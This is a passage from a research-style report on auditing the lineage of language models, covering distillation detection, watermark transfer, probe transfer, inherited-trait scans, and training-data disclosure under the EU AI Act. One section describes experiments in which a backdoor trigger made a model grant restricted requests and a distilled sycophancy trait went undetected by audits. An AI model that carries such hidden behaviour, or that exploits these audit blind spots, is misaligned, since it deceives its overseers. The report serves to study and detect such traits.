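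| Compared with Pythia 1.4B | Relation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on general chat | Descendant | 0.82 |
| Trained separately on the same corpus without duplicates | Independent | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned on a company's documentation | Descendant | 0.77 |
| Ten models from other developers | Independent | 0.49 to 0.65 |

The independent Pythia model was more similar than one of the true descendants. The published method would have classified the two independent models as related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. Zhu and colleagues found the same problem when they compared next-token probabilities. Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2, differed from it more than two independently trained models did.

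As evidence of descent, agents' habits have a similar weakness. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared the action sequences of ten coding agents. A student distilled from Claude 3.7 was about half as far from its teacher in behaviour as other pairs were from each other. But models released around the same time also behaved alike.

Output similarity is still useful for choosing which pairs to investigate. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models, including those that share no weights, after only 250 runs of each. It uses the results to generate hypotheses for more specific tests.

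### Detecting a student with different weights

Distillation is harder to prove because the student may share neither starting weights nor training order with its teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use an earlier version of the student as a reference. For text written by each candidate teacher, they calculate

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the student

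One can look for a student model's teacher by comparing the student's loss on each candidate teacher's text with the loss of an earlier version of the student. The teacher whose text shows the largest drop in loss is the most likely source. Without the earlier version, the student's loss mainly reflects how easy each teacher's text is to predict.

Researchers tested a method for identifying a student model's teacher. They trained 19 students with 1.5 billion to 4 billion weights on answers from three teachers, then tested them on different questions. The method ranked the true teacher first among four candidates for every student. In one series of tests, training on 32 examples was enough. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for each of the six Qwen and Llama students that DeepSeek released, and for a seventh model trained on R1's text. This required R1's written reasoning,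 and accuracy fell to zero when the researchers used only its final answers, so the method may not work when companies hide their models' reasoning.

It is harder to decide whether any of the candidates was the teacher. The top candidate is named only if it leads the next one by a set threshold. When this threshold was chosen without any examples from the teacher being tested, only 46 of 76 decisions were right. With the true teacher removed from the list, the full procedure wrongly named another candidate for 5 of the 19 students. Most students of the Llama teacher were missed because that teacher left a much weaker signal than the two reasoning models did.

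Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, using its preview version as the reference. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first by a wide margin, and it was released between the two QwQ versions. The researchers treat this as a preliminary sign that Alibaba used R1's output. The result could look much the same if QwQ learned from a third model that resembles R1.

*Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) calibrates a test for distillation by training two groups of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning and the other only on reference answers. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama 3.2 3B as the student, the test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. The study was small, and in practice a tester would have to guess how the suspect model was trained.

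### Watermarks that pass to the student

A teacher's owner can make detection easier by watermarking all of the teacher's output. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into green and red lists at each position, and the teacher is made slightly more likely to choose green tokens. A student trained on enough of this text learns some of the same preferences. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a test that feeds watermarked text to the suspected student and counts how many of its predicted next tokens are green. If half the vocabulary is green, an unrelated model should predict about 5,000 green tokens in 10,000 independent positions, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,250 would be five standard deviations above that average.

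*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that watermarked training text leaves a detectable trace in the student model. A tester with access to the student's weights could detect the trace with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a tester without the weights needed at least 10% for the same confidence. The trace was weaker when the student was trained with a form of LoRA.

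Newer watermarks leave the teacher's average probabilities unchanged. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe a method in which the key gives every possible next token v a number R between 0 and 1, and the teacher writes the token with the highest value of

R^(1/p)

where p is the token's ordinary probability. Suppose "big" has a probability of 0.6 and "large" has 0.4, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.7. The values are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.32 and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the teacher writes "large". Over many random keys, it would still write "big" 60% of the time. Someone with the key can detect that the chosen tokens have unusually high numbers.

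Such traces are faint in a student. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, distilled a 14-billion-weight reasoning model into 1,200 students with 24 different architectures and sizes. An existing test that uses only the students' text detected 29% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and about 1% when it depended on three.

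Their own method caught 79% and 45%. They run the suspect's text through a small separate model and calculate how that model's weights would have to change to make the text more probable. They do the same with text the teacher generated under the real key and under 999 decoy keys, and remove the changes that ordinary models' text also produces. If the suspect's result is closer to the real key's than to any decoy's, the p-value is 1/1,000.

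With the three-token watermark, the method did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training text was watermarked. It detected more than nine in ten students only when 75% was watermarked. The students had learned mathematics from the teacher, and tests on code or ordinary chat found almost no trace. Storing the weights less precisely or applying reinforcement learning did not remove the trace, but further SFT on other reasoning text reduced detection to about chance. An idealized test that used the students' weights and their own distillation data still worked on most of them, so the trace remained in the weights.

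Watermarks may become a more common source of evidence, since Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic has watermarked the text of Claude models released since August 2026. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a watermark hidden in the scores that a teacher model gives a student model's answers, so the teacher does not need to write any text for the student. The watermark appeared in the form of the student's answers and in how it solved problems, and further training did not remove it completely.

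The table compares the access each kind of evidence needs and the links in a lineage on which researchers have tested it.

| Evidence | What the tester needs | Fine-tuning | Continued pretraining | Distillation into other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training order | Suspect's probabilities or many answers, and the ancestor's data order | Works in most cases | Works on similar data | Not tested |
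| Weights | Both models' weights | Works | Works after hundreds of billions of tokens | Treats the student as unrelated |
| Planted fingerprint | Queries, and preparation before release | Sometimes erased | Not compared here | Not compared here |
| Similar answers | Queries | Unreliable | Unreliable | Suggestive |
| Comparison with an earlier version | Probabilities from both versions and the teacher's reasoning | Not the aim | Not the aim | Works for known candidates |
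| Watermark | Suspect's text and the teacher's secret key | Not the aim | Not the aim | Works if much of the data is marked |

### From ancestry to a particular source

Proof of descent shows that a source is part of a model's training history, but not that the source still affects the model. Llemma's hidden units line up with Llama 2's because the two models share starting weights that were set before any training, so they would line up whichever documents Llama 2 had seen. Similarly, a watermark proves that a student trained on the teacher's text, but the teacher may have passed on nothing from a rare document.

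The training-order test comes closer, because it detects traces of the training documents themselves. An owner could apply it to the pages of a single source. A positive result would show that some of those pages had left a trace in the descendant. The owner wouldn't need a matching model trained without the source for comparison, because the shuffle had already put the pages in random order.

A small source would rarely provide enough pages for this test. If the correlation were 0.02, the test would need about 15,500 pages, based on the sample-size formula used earlier for matched pairs and the same error rates. At that correlation, an obscure website with 3,000 pages would typically give a t-value of about 1.1 and a p-value of 0.14. Even a clear result could come entirely from pages seen near the end of training, so it would not show that the effect of the early pages had lasted.

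## What can an audit find or rule out in a descendant?

Suppose an auditor has used the tests of descent to identify a model's ancestor and now wants to know whether the model inherited a particular trait or traces of a particular source. A source can leave several kinds of trace, and a check for one kind can miss the others.

| Trace | Suitable check | Access needed | What a negative result means |
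|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a document or collection | Compare its probability with that of matched documents the ancestor never saw | Token probabilities, the documents and good controls | Almost nothing for one document; for a large, well-matched collection, any average effect is probably small |
| Visible trait | Ask about it under several system prompts, including the one used in training | Queries, and knowledge of the trait | The trait did not appear under those prompts |
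| Preference for one word or name | Scan the whole vocabulary for unusually probable tokens | All next-token probabilities, and comparison models without the trait | No strong preference for a single token; other behaviour remains possible |
| Internal representation of a known trait | Apply a classifier trained on the ancestor's activations | Both models' weights, and labelled examples | That classifier no longer reads the trait, which the model may represent differently |
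| Behaviour behind a trigger | Try the suspected trigger | Queries, and a good guess at the trigger | Very little if the guess was wrong |
| Changed response to later training | Give the model and a reference the same small update, then compare | Permission to train both, and a close reference | No detectable difference for that update and that measure |

### Reading a trait from the activations

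To build a linear probe for harmful requests, an auditor runs labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the model, records the activations x at one layer, and fits weights w and an offset b so that

score = w · x + b

is higher for the harmful prompts. The auditor must therefore know in advance what to look for.

Fine-tuning changes the activations, so a probe trained on an ancestor might fail on its descendants. Tsatsos tested this in October 2026 in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained a probe on each of four base models, using 450 prompts from XSTest, a collection in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words. He then applied each probe unchanged to the reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning that base on R1's text, and to the original developer's chat version of that base.

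He also measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and how far it had turned in each successor.

| Base model | AUC on the base | Change in R1-distilled model | Rotation | Change in chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
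| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models, even where the direction had turned by 35°. This is partly because a probe responds only to movement along w. Suppose each activation had two numbers and the probe used only the first. If the difference between unsafe and safe prompts changed from (2, 0) to (2, 1.15), its direction would turn by 30°, but the first number would still differ by 2. An auditor should therefore test a probe on the descendant rather than assume that the rotation has broken it.

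A threshold for flagging prompts was less reliable than the ranking. On prompts from a second collection, OR-Bench, the change in AUC was again small, between −0.015 and +0.053. But a threshold that flagged 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts flagged only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models. The probes responded partly to alarming wording. On OR-Bench, the Llama probe's AUC was 0.669, barely above the 0.640 of a classifier that used only the text.

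The experiment tested inheritance through copied weights, even for the distilled models, because those models started from the same base weights on which Tsatsos had trained the probe. He did not train a probe on R1, the teacher, and look for the same representation in its students. Such a probe would probably not transfer directly, because activations are arranged differently in a student with different starting weights. Tsatsos cites earlier Anthropic work in which a direction that revealed a hidden trigger worked across backdoored models with the same base, but not across different bases.

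Harmfulness is also a broad concept that a model can learn from many sources, so finding it in a descendant is not evidence about any particular source. To attribute a reading to a small source, the auditor would have to show that the reading is weaker in a model whose ancestor was not trained on that source.

Vo and colleagues came closer to detecting an inherited trait when they measured the owl preference inside their students, but only because they had the original model and teachers known to have that preference. An auditor who had only the tenth-generation student and didn't know which trait to look for could not have repeated the test.

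### Searching without knowing the trait

An auditor can detect a preference for a single word without having the ancestor model or knowing which trait to look for. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) fine-tuned teachers to favour one token, such as "seven" or a brand name, and distilled them into students using soft labels. The students' loss excluded that token, so no student trained directly on its probability. In Pythia-410M, the token's probability on neutral prompts still rose from 0.007% to about 50%.

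The cause lay in how a language model scores tokens. Each token i has a row of output weights, wᵢ, and its score is

scoreᵢ = wᵢ · h

where h is the final set of activations. The rows for "seven" and "eight" point in similar directions. When the student matched the teacher's raised probabilities for "eight", "six" and "nine", it shifted h in a way that also raised "seven". Removing from the row for "seven" the part it shared with its neighbours cut the token's probability below 0.1%, and left predictions of ordinary text unchanged.

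Deleting a name from the training targets therefore doesn't reliably delete a preference for it. Using a different base model doesn't reliably keep the preference from passing on either. It passed at full strength from Pythia to RedPajama-3B, which another team had pretrained independently but with the same tokenizer.

The preference was easy to find in the finished student. Madl measured every token's probability on neutral prompts and looked for the largest rise relative to a group of clean students, which were trained without the trait. Some of the 50,000 tokens will rise by chance, so he compared the suspect's largest rise with that of each clean student. This scan separated students with the trait from clean ones with an AUC of 0.999 in Pythia and 0.996 in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The favoured token was among the top five in all 32 tests on each family, even when its probability had reached only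 about 0.03%.

Outsiders can seldom make the clean students, which need the same base model and training recipe as the suspect but a teacher that lacks the trait. An auditor can instead compare the suspect with its base model, but this comparison also picks up changes from ordinary post-training. When Madl compared the released OLMo 2 1B chat model with its base, the tokens that had risen most included "always", "often", "usually" and "avoid". A faint inherited preference could easily go unnoticed among such changes.

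Conditional behaviour was much harder to audit. Madl trained a Gemma 3 1B teacher to agree with a user's claims whether or not they were true, and again left the obvious words of agreement and correction out of the student's loss. The student acquired 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree with false claims. The scan flagged the student as unusual but did not identify any responsible token, and editing the rows of the most suspicious tokens did not change the behaviour.

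A backdoor was even harder to detect. Madl used a harmless stand-in, a secret trigger that made the model grant requests labelled as restricted. Neutral prompts never contained the trigger, so the scan picked up only a side effect in the words the model used to comply. He then searched for an artificial prompt that would make the model comply without the trigger, expecting this to be easier in a backdoored model. It was harder in the backdoored Gemma than in clean models, and the backdoored Qwen fell within the clean models' normal range. Madl did not try using probes, searching for the trigger itself, or fine-tuning the model further, so one of those might still work.

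An auditor with access to the teacher can also try to predict transfer before the student is trained. Madl compared the direction of the student's first training step with the direction the teacher moved when it acquired the trait. In a small image classifier, this comparison predicted transfer almost perfectly. For token preferences, it gave an AUC of 0.94 in Pythia-1B but 0.49, no better than guessing, in Qwen. In some models, therefore, a score that predicts no transfer would not be evidence against it.

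All these experiments tested one step of soft-label distillation, mostly in models with fewer than 5 billion weights, and the teachers had acquired their traits just beforehand. The results show which checks can find a strong, recent trait. A trait from a small source early in pretraining would probably be fainter, and so harder to find with the same checks.

### Why equal scores cannot settle how a model will train

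Benchmarks measure a model's current weights, whereas further training depends on how the loss changes around those weights. If an update moves the weights θ by a small amount δ, the new loss is approximately

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the slope of the loss and H is its curvature. Two models can have the same L(θ) but different slopes and curvatures, so the same kind of update can damage one more than the other. This may be why models that scored alike in Lu and colleagues' and Feng and colleagues' experiments diverged after further training.

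Differences of this kind can come from the training method rather than the data. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested a method that penalizes high curvature. After fine-tuning on code, models pretrained this way forgot up to 80% less than ordinary ones when compared at the same fine-tuning loss. A difference in how two models respond to training therefore does not by itself show that either inherited the effects of a data source.

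The direct check is to train the descendant and a reference model a little further and compare the results. The auditor copies both models, measures the behaviour of interest, trains each copy on the same examples in the same order with the same settings, and measures again:

difference = (candidate before − candidate after) − (reference before − reference after)

If the measure is a refusal rate, a negative difference means the candidate kept more of its refusals. The auditor should repeat the update with several random seeds, since one pair of runs can differ by chance.

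The result also depends on how the model is fine-tuned and what is measured. *CapTrack* (2026) fine-tuned models on legal text with and without general replay data, and found that replay reduced forgetting of some abilities and increased it for others, depending on the model and the training method. A single test score could therefore miss or misrepresent a real difference. The check would take less compute with LoRA, but LoRA restricts how the weights can change, so the result may not hold for full fine-tuning.

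The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. Lu and colleagues found a protection of 3.0 points when the safety text made up about 0.1% of the model's training, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between runs. With the error rates used earlier, detecting that effect would take

n ≈ [ (1.645 + 0.842) × 4.5 / 3.0 ]² ≈ 14

pairs of runs. An effect of 0.5 points, the figure they measured at a share of 0.0125%, would take about 500 pairs if the runs varied as much.

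Updating both members of 14 pairs on 50 million tokens each takes 1.4 billion training tokens. At the rate implied by the $2.75 million cost of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, the processor time would cost less than $1,000, though short runs are less efficient and the tests before and after the updates cost extra. Five hundred pairs would cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is still far less than pretraining a twin.

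Finding a reference model is the bigger obstacle. The ideal is a counterfactual twin, trained the same way but without the source, which almost never exists for an early source. A sibling fine-tuned from the same base also inherited the source, so comparing the two could cancel out the source's effect. A checkpoint from before the source appeared has had less training, and another developer's model differs in its data, optimizer and much else. If the source came late and the developer has published the earlier checkpoint and the data, an auditor can repeat the last stage without the source, as Banaei and colleagues did. For most early sources, the check can show that a descendant trains unusually but can't identify the cause.

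### Declared ancestry on Hugging Face

Written records could fill the gaps these tests leave, if developers kept them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Some family trees were nearly 40 generations deep. About 67% of the models had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model, but a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

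Laufer and colleagues could count only the relationships that developers had declared. Later surveys suggest how much this misses:

- *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1.92 million models named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset in the standard fields. Some of the rest are original models with no base to name, but every trained model has training data.
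- *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that 52.7% of the language models it studied, or 167,089, did not state how they reused another model. A reader might see that B came from A without learning whether B was fine-tuned or only compressed.
- *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) generated inventories of models' components from a snapshot of 2.94 million models. On average, the part drawn from model cards was only 19.5% complete.

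A declared parent model is a useful lead, and an auditor can check it using the weight comparisons described earlier. If no parent is declared, that is not evidence that the model is original. Even a complete family tree would include only models, so an auditor looking for a small data source also needs the ancestor's training data.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Enforcement began a year later, and models already on the market before the rule took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but it does not have to give the exact data mixture. For text, a provider can choose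 one of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

A company that modifies someone else's model has lighter duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that if the company cannot know or estimate the original model's figure, it should use a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risks and a third of 10²³ for others. A company above the threshold must name the model it modified but has to summarize only the data it added.

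Few modifications reach the one-third threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and added 839 billion, or about 6%, to make V3.1. Another company that did the same would fall far short of the threshold, as would nearly everyone who fine-tunes. The chain of public summaries can therefore stop at the first modified model.

Compliance has improved from a low start. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. When enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* graded most of the 39 summaries it assessed C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since counted 80 and cites a press report that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance.

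### Would the records reveal a small source, its timing or a teacher?

Even a complete summary may not reveal a source under 1%, depending on how the provider obtained it. A provider must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the data from all public datasets used for that type of content. If public datasets supplied half of a model's text, a dataset that made up 1% of the total would be 2% of the public part, so a general description would be enough. For licensed collections, the provider only has to confirm that it used some and tick the type of content.

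Websites that the provider scraped itself are more likely to appear. In the template, providers list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, and small companies list fewer. An obscure site with a few thousand pages could make that list, because many sites are much smaller. But if the provider took the same pages from Common Crawl, it would report Common Crawl as a public dataset and would not have to list the site. The European Commission also recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. This might be the most direct way for a site's owner to find out, but providers do not have to answer.

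The summary gives the dates on which the provider collected data and combines all stages of training, so it would not show when in training a source appeared. To determine that for a single source, an auditor would need data-order records like those the OLMo and Pythia projects published. Providers must also keep technical documentation on the training process and data, though open-source models without systemic risk may be exempt. The AI Office can request this documentation, but the public has no right to see it.

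A teacher's identity is the fact most likely to appear in a summary. A provider that generates training text with another model must name that model if it is on the market and describe it otherwise. But if the generated text came in a public dataset, the provider only has to report the dataset, not the teacher. Nor does it have to name models that only cleaned or labelled the data. A small distillation into someone else's model, such as the one behind DeepSeek's Qwen and Llama students, would probably fall below the one-third threshold and need no summary. DeepSeek chose to name R1 as the teacher, but if a developer didn't disclose this, an auditor would have to rely on the tests for distillation described earlier.
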